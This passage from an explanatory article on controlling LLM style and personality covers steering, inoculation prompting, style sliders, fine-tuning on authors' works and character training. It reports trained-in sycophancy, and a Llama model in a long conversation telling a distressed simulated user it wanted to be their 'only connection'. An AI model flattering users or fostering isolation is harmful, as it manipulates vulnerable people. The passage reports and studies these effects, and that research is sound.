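| Hallucination, Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

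Steering only partly prevented the traits, and for hallucination it changed the model's refusals far more than the trait itself. Most of that change was beneficial, because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals and steering reversed much of the damage. But the effect was unintended, and Llama became slightly less safe with sycophancy steering. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points, so a developer checking only general ability would again have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single training run, which makes the small changes for sycophancy unreliable, but the large drops for hallucination appeared in all three models.

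*Inoculation prompting* works on a similar principle without editing the activations. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, such as "flatter the user", to the training examples, and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the flattery in the examples, training does less to make the model flattering in general. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the model may still show the trait when something in a prompt triggers it. The method can also affect other traits. In one experiment, inoculating a model against writing in Spanish changed how much it learned to write in capital letters, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

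### Several styles at once

ChatGPT offered seven base styles and four further settings that could each be "more", "less" or default, giving at least 567 combinations. A setting that works well by itself may not work well in every combination.

Labroo and colleagues repeated their five-level tests while a second attribute varied at random. The table shows the rank correlations for stories, first with the attribute alone and then with both attributes varying. With five levels, swapping two neighbouring texts lowers a perfect score of 1 to 0.9.

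| Attribute (and the second one) | Llama 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.81 → 0.33 | 0.95 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.70 | 0.93 → 0.83 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45 → −0.07 | 0.92 → 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.64 |
| Politeness (clarity) | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.72 | 0.96 → 0.92 |
| Formality (assertiveness) | 0.93 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
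| Assertiveness (formality) | 0.67 → 0.41 | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.97 → 0.89 |

Every score fell, though by very different amounts. Llama largely lost control of humour, while Qwen's humour got worse by less than half a swap per story. The paper's title, *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, is too pessimistic about the better models. Clarity fell most. One likely reason is that models normally write clearly, so the lower levels require them to write badly on purpose. Polite padding also makes a text less clear. A joke in the middle of an argument takes up space and changes how serious the argument sounds, even though Labroo and colleagues chose pairs that people regard as independent.

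#### Sliders for style

Words such as "a bit funnier" don't specify an exact amount. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* describes a system that turns phrases in a prompt into sliders, switches and menus. Each slider uses the model as its own expert, as described earlier, scaling the effect of a phrase such as "funny" by a number λ between 0 and 3. With several sliders, the program adds the changes in log probability:

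log p̃(token) = log p(token | request) + λ₁ · F₁(token) + λ₂ · F₂(token) + …

(before rescaling, where each F is the change due to one phrase).

In a test on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, moving a slider one step on a seven-point scale raised the intensity, as judged by GPT-5-mini, by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 1 point for a perfectly calibrated control. Writing a setting such as "formality: 2/7" into the prompt gave 0.32 points per step. Higher values of λ didn't help, because the effect stopped growing at about 3.3.

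Twelve people also used the system to reproduce given texts. Their results met an average of 3.61 of four requirements, compared with 3.31 when they used an ordinary chat with the same model. The gain is modest, but the system also highlights the words that each slider setting encouraged or discouraged, so people could see what it did.

The sum in the formula doesn't account for interference. The program measures the effects of "funny" and "persuasive" separately, each against the bare request, so it misses any effect that appears only when a text is both. Adding persona vectors can also give uneven results. Lambert describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which adding the vectors for "inventive" and "outgoing" raised a model's extraversion score by 1.13 but its openness score by only 0.20.

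### Training a style or asking for it

A prompt may be enough to set a broad tone, but imitating a particular writer is harder. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading writing programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The models first worked from a prompt with instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

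The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. A ratio of 8.16 corresponds to readers choosing the AI 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. The table converts all the ratios to percentages in this way.

| Readers and question | AI passage preferred, prompt | AI passage preferred, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert readers, quality of the writing | 27% | 58% |
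| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of the writing | 57% | 70% |

The experts had clearly disliked the prompted passages, but fine-tuning greatly changed their judgments. The researchers attribute the dislike partly to clichés and other typical features of AI writing, which fine-tuning reduced. An AI-text detector identified 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

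*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study, reports that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average, so the two methods didn't have equal amounts of information. More text alone probably doesn't explain the result, since imitations weren't better for authors with larger collected works. The prompted models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were also all from 2024, and newer models may do better with a prompt. Fine-tuning and generation cost a median of $81 per author, but OpenAI has since closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers.

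Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) report a similar advantage for personalities in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones, into three open models, and found this more effective than standing instructions or steering the activations. Lambert, who also worked on the project, describes how Anthropic has trained Claude's character in much the same way. Claude writes questions relevant to a desired trait, answers them and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. Researchers check how each trait changes its behaviour.

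One advantage of a prompt is that users can change it for each task. When Shi and colleagues tested prompts on GPT-4o-mini, an instruction to be warm in every answer lowered its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%, while an instruction to be warm about feelings but direct about facts gave the best score of all the prompts they tried. Prompts can also have unexpected effects. The instruction to be warm in every answer raised Llama 8B's score on school maths from 39% to 65%, perhaps because its detailed wording encouraged more careful reasoning, but halved its score on medical reasoning. A developer can delete a troublesome prompt the same day, whereas OpenAI's goblins persisted after the personality that had produced them was gone.

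Training doesn't guarantee a stable personality either. Lambert describes work by Lu and colleagues on long conversations in which Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted away from its usual assistant personality. After a simulated user in distress had asked for it to be "just you and me forever", the model replied that it wanted to be the user's "only connection". Lu and colleagues found a direction v in the activations that separates the assistant from other characters, and set a minimum τ for how far the activations h must point along it:

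h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the activations fall below the minimum, the formula adds just enough of v to bring them back up to it, and otherwise it leaves them unchanged. With this correction, the model still wrote that it was happy to be a confidant, but its reply included a warning that cutting off other people wasn't healthy.
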